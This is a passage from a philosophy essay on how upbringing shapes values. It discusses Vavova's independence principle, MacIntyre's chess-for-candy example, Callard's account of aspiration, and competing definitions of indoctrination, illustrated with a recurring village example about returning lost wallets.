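Vavova concludes that you should become less confident to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. Independent means that you can't use the disputed belief, or the arguments for it, to show that you are reliable. By this standard, Cohen probably should have worried. After his years at Oxford, he still thought that Harvard trained philosophers just as well. If there is a fact about whether the distinction is sound, one of two equally good schools was leading its students to the wrong view, and he had no independent reason to think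 it was Harvard.

Suppose a committed villager learns that people in the next valley think finders may keep what they find, and that she would think so too if she had grown up there. This needn't shake her as much as Cohen's discovery shook him. She can look for evidence that doesn't depend on her mother's lessons. She could ask people in the next valley how they felt when they lost their own money. If they say it was awful but that finders have a right to keep what they find, they at least agree with her about the harm, and the two villages can argue about whether finders have that right.

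Vavova's principle is less helpful for her deepest beliefs. If she set aside everything she learned as a child about how to treat people, she might have nothing left to help her judge whether her upbringing misled her. The principle doesn't require her to give up those beliefs just because she can't check them from outside. She would first need some positive reason to think she is wrong. That is a relief to her, but it would equally protect the beliefs of someone whose parents taught him to despise strangers and kept him away from them. He might have no good reason to doubt those beliefs until he met some strangers.

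### Chess for candy

The villager whose parents gave her coins for handing in wallets came to care about the owners. Alasdair MacIntyre gives the best-known example of this kind of change in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagines a clever seven-year-old who doesn't want to play chess but badly wants candy. An adult offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and always plays so that winning is difficult but possible. The child agrees and tries hard to win.

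As long as the child wants only the candy, she has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. But MacIntyre hopes that she will come to enjoy things specific to chess, such as a certain kind of analysis and strategic imagination. If she cheated then, she would be cheating only herself, because winning that way wouldn't give her any of these. MacIntyre calls the candy an external good because she could also get it in other ways, such as by tidying her room, whereas she can get the internal goods of chess only by playing chess or something very like it.

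Someone who watched only the honest games might not see when a child who plays chess for candy starts to value the game itself. The candy alone doesn't explain the change. A child who reasoned well from her desire for candy would conclude that she should play, win and cheat, but never that chess was worth playing without a reward.

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, turns Strawson's regress into a dilemma about this kind of change. If a new value follows from the values a person already has, she is only working out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't, it seems to come from accident or other people's influence, so she hasn't changed herself. Someone who joins a gym because she already values her health is an example of the first case. So is a banker who left Wall Street for clown school because he had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager, since he needed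 courage but didn't have to learn what was good about being a clown.

Callard thinks there is a third possibility, which she calls aspiration. A person can have an inkling of a value and work to grasp it better. For example, someone who is moved by a concert may start going to more concerts and taking a class, although she is often bored and sometimes pretends, even to herself, that she isn't. She can't say exactly what she is after, because only people who already love the music can hear it properly. She relies on friends and teachers who love it, and needs them less as she learns. Years later she may say that she had wanted to hear the music this way all along.

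According to Callard, the regress arises because philosophers assume that the earlier self must have the authority to decide what the later self should value. They then have to ask where the earlier self got that authority, which leads them back to a still earlier self. An aspirant instead thinks that her present taste falls short, and she tries to live up to the person she hopes to become. Her present desires and ideas can still cause everything she does, so the future doesn't have to cause the past. But whether those desires and ideas succeed depends on how well they lead her towards the value she is trying to see.

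MacIntyre's child doesn't begin as an aspirant, since she isn't trying to value anything new. But she starts to aspire if she can't stop thinking about a surprising chess sacrifice she saw and borrows a book of old games to find out what else there is, with no candy for reading it. The adult who arranged her first lesson couldn't have done this for her.

Callard explains well how a person can acquire new values through her own efforts, but her account doesn't refute the Basic Argument. Strawson could ask why the sacrifice caught this child's attention and not her brother's, and she didn't choose whatever explains that. But he never denied that people can change themselves, only that they can be ultimately responsible for the result. Even if she was lucky to be the kind of person who would try, the selfish villager who learned to pay attention to others changed through her own efforts, unlike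 her neighbour with the altered brain.

Aspiration isn't always admirable, though. A recruit to a cult may also have an inkling of something wonderful, look up to people who seem to understand it and work for years to see what they see.

### Education and indoctrination

People generally agree that the recruit's teachers are indoctrinating him and that a good chess teacher isn't indoctrinating anyone, but philosophers have struggled to say what the difference is. *The Nature of Indoctrination and Its Role in a Proper Education* (Lopez, 2013) reviews the main proposals.

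Whether teaching is indoctrination seems to depend on more than its content. Antony Flew thought that indoctrinators teach doctrines that are false or that nobody knows to be true, and John Wilson thought that they teach people to be certain of things for which there is no publicly acceptable evidence. Lopez tests Flew's view with a medieval scholar who teaches his students that the earth is the centre of the universe, a false belief that was a pillar of the dominant theology. The scholar relies on the best evidence he has and quietly hopes that his students will learn to inquire as he does, so he seems to be mistaken rather than an indoctrinator. If the elders punished every child who asked why wallets should go back to their owners, they would be indoctrinating the children even though the belief they were teaching was true.

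That suggests the method matters. An educator gives reasons, while an indoctrinator uses drill, rewards, fear or isolation. But if every use of such methods were indoctrination, all parents would be indoctrinating their children. Nobody can reason a two-year-old into leaving the cat alone, and even good teachers make children learn things by heart. The adult in MacIntyre's example used candy. Feinberg thought that even the habit of thinking critically has to start with methods like these, since a child who doesn't yet care about reasons can't be given a reason to care about them.

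Other philosophers look at what the teacher is trying to achieve. I. A. Snook defined indoctrination as teaching something with the intention that people believe it "regardless of the evidence". R. M. Hare thought that an indoctrinator tries to stop children from ever reasoning as adults, and that parents may teach a small child a rule without explaining it as long as they mean her to question it later. Harvey Siegel focuses on the result, a person who holds beliefs without regard to evidence. The result seems to matter more to the learner, because a child may come to question what she was taught even if her parents never considered whether she would, and parents who intend to explain their rules may never do so.

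Lopez argues that all these proposals focus too much on beliefs. Indoctrination also changes what a person values, and so how much weight she gives evidence before she has looked at it. A cult member may reason quite well and still dismiss every criticism, because he has learned to care more about loyalty than about being right. Lopez doesn't think this is always harmful. He gives military training and law school as examples of adults using similar techniques on themselves to become the people they have good reason to want to be. He also thinks schools can't avoid shaping children's values.

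These are good reasons not to treat every non-rational influence as a wrong. But a recruit who signs up for army training can compare it with his earlier life, while a four-year-old can't compare her upbringing with anything before it. Her ability to revise what she learned later in life matters most. This ability is a matter of degree, like Feinberg's self-making, and having it doesn't mean she should hold her values lightly. A woman who would stop caring about other people after one clever argument hasn't had a better education than her neighbours. The child should grow up able to notice when something really does count against what she was taught, and to change her mind in response.

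Suppose two women have always returned whatever they found, as they were taught to as children. One grew up hearing that only wicked people ask why, while the other's parents later talked with her about what the rule was for. One night each woman finds a set of car keys outside an inn, and the owner of the keys comes looking for them, very drunk. The first woman hands them over at once because they are his. The second tells him he can have them in the morning and walks him home.
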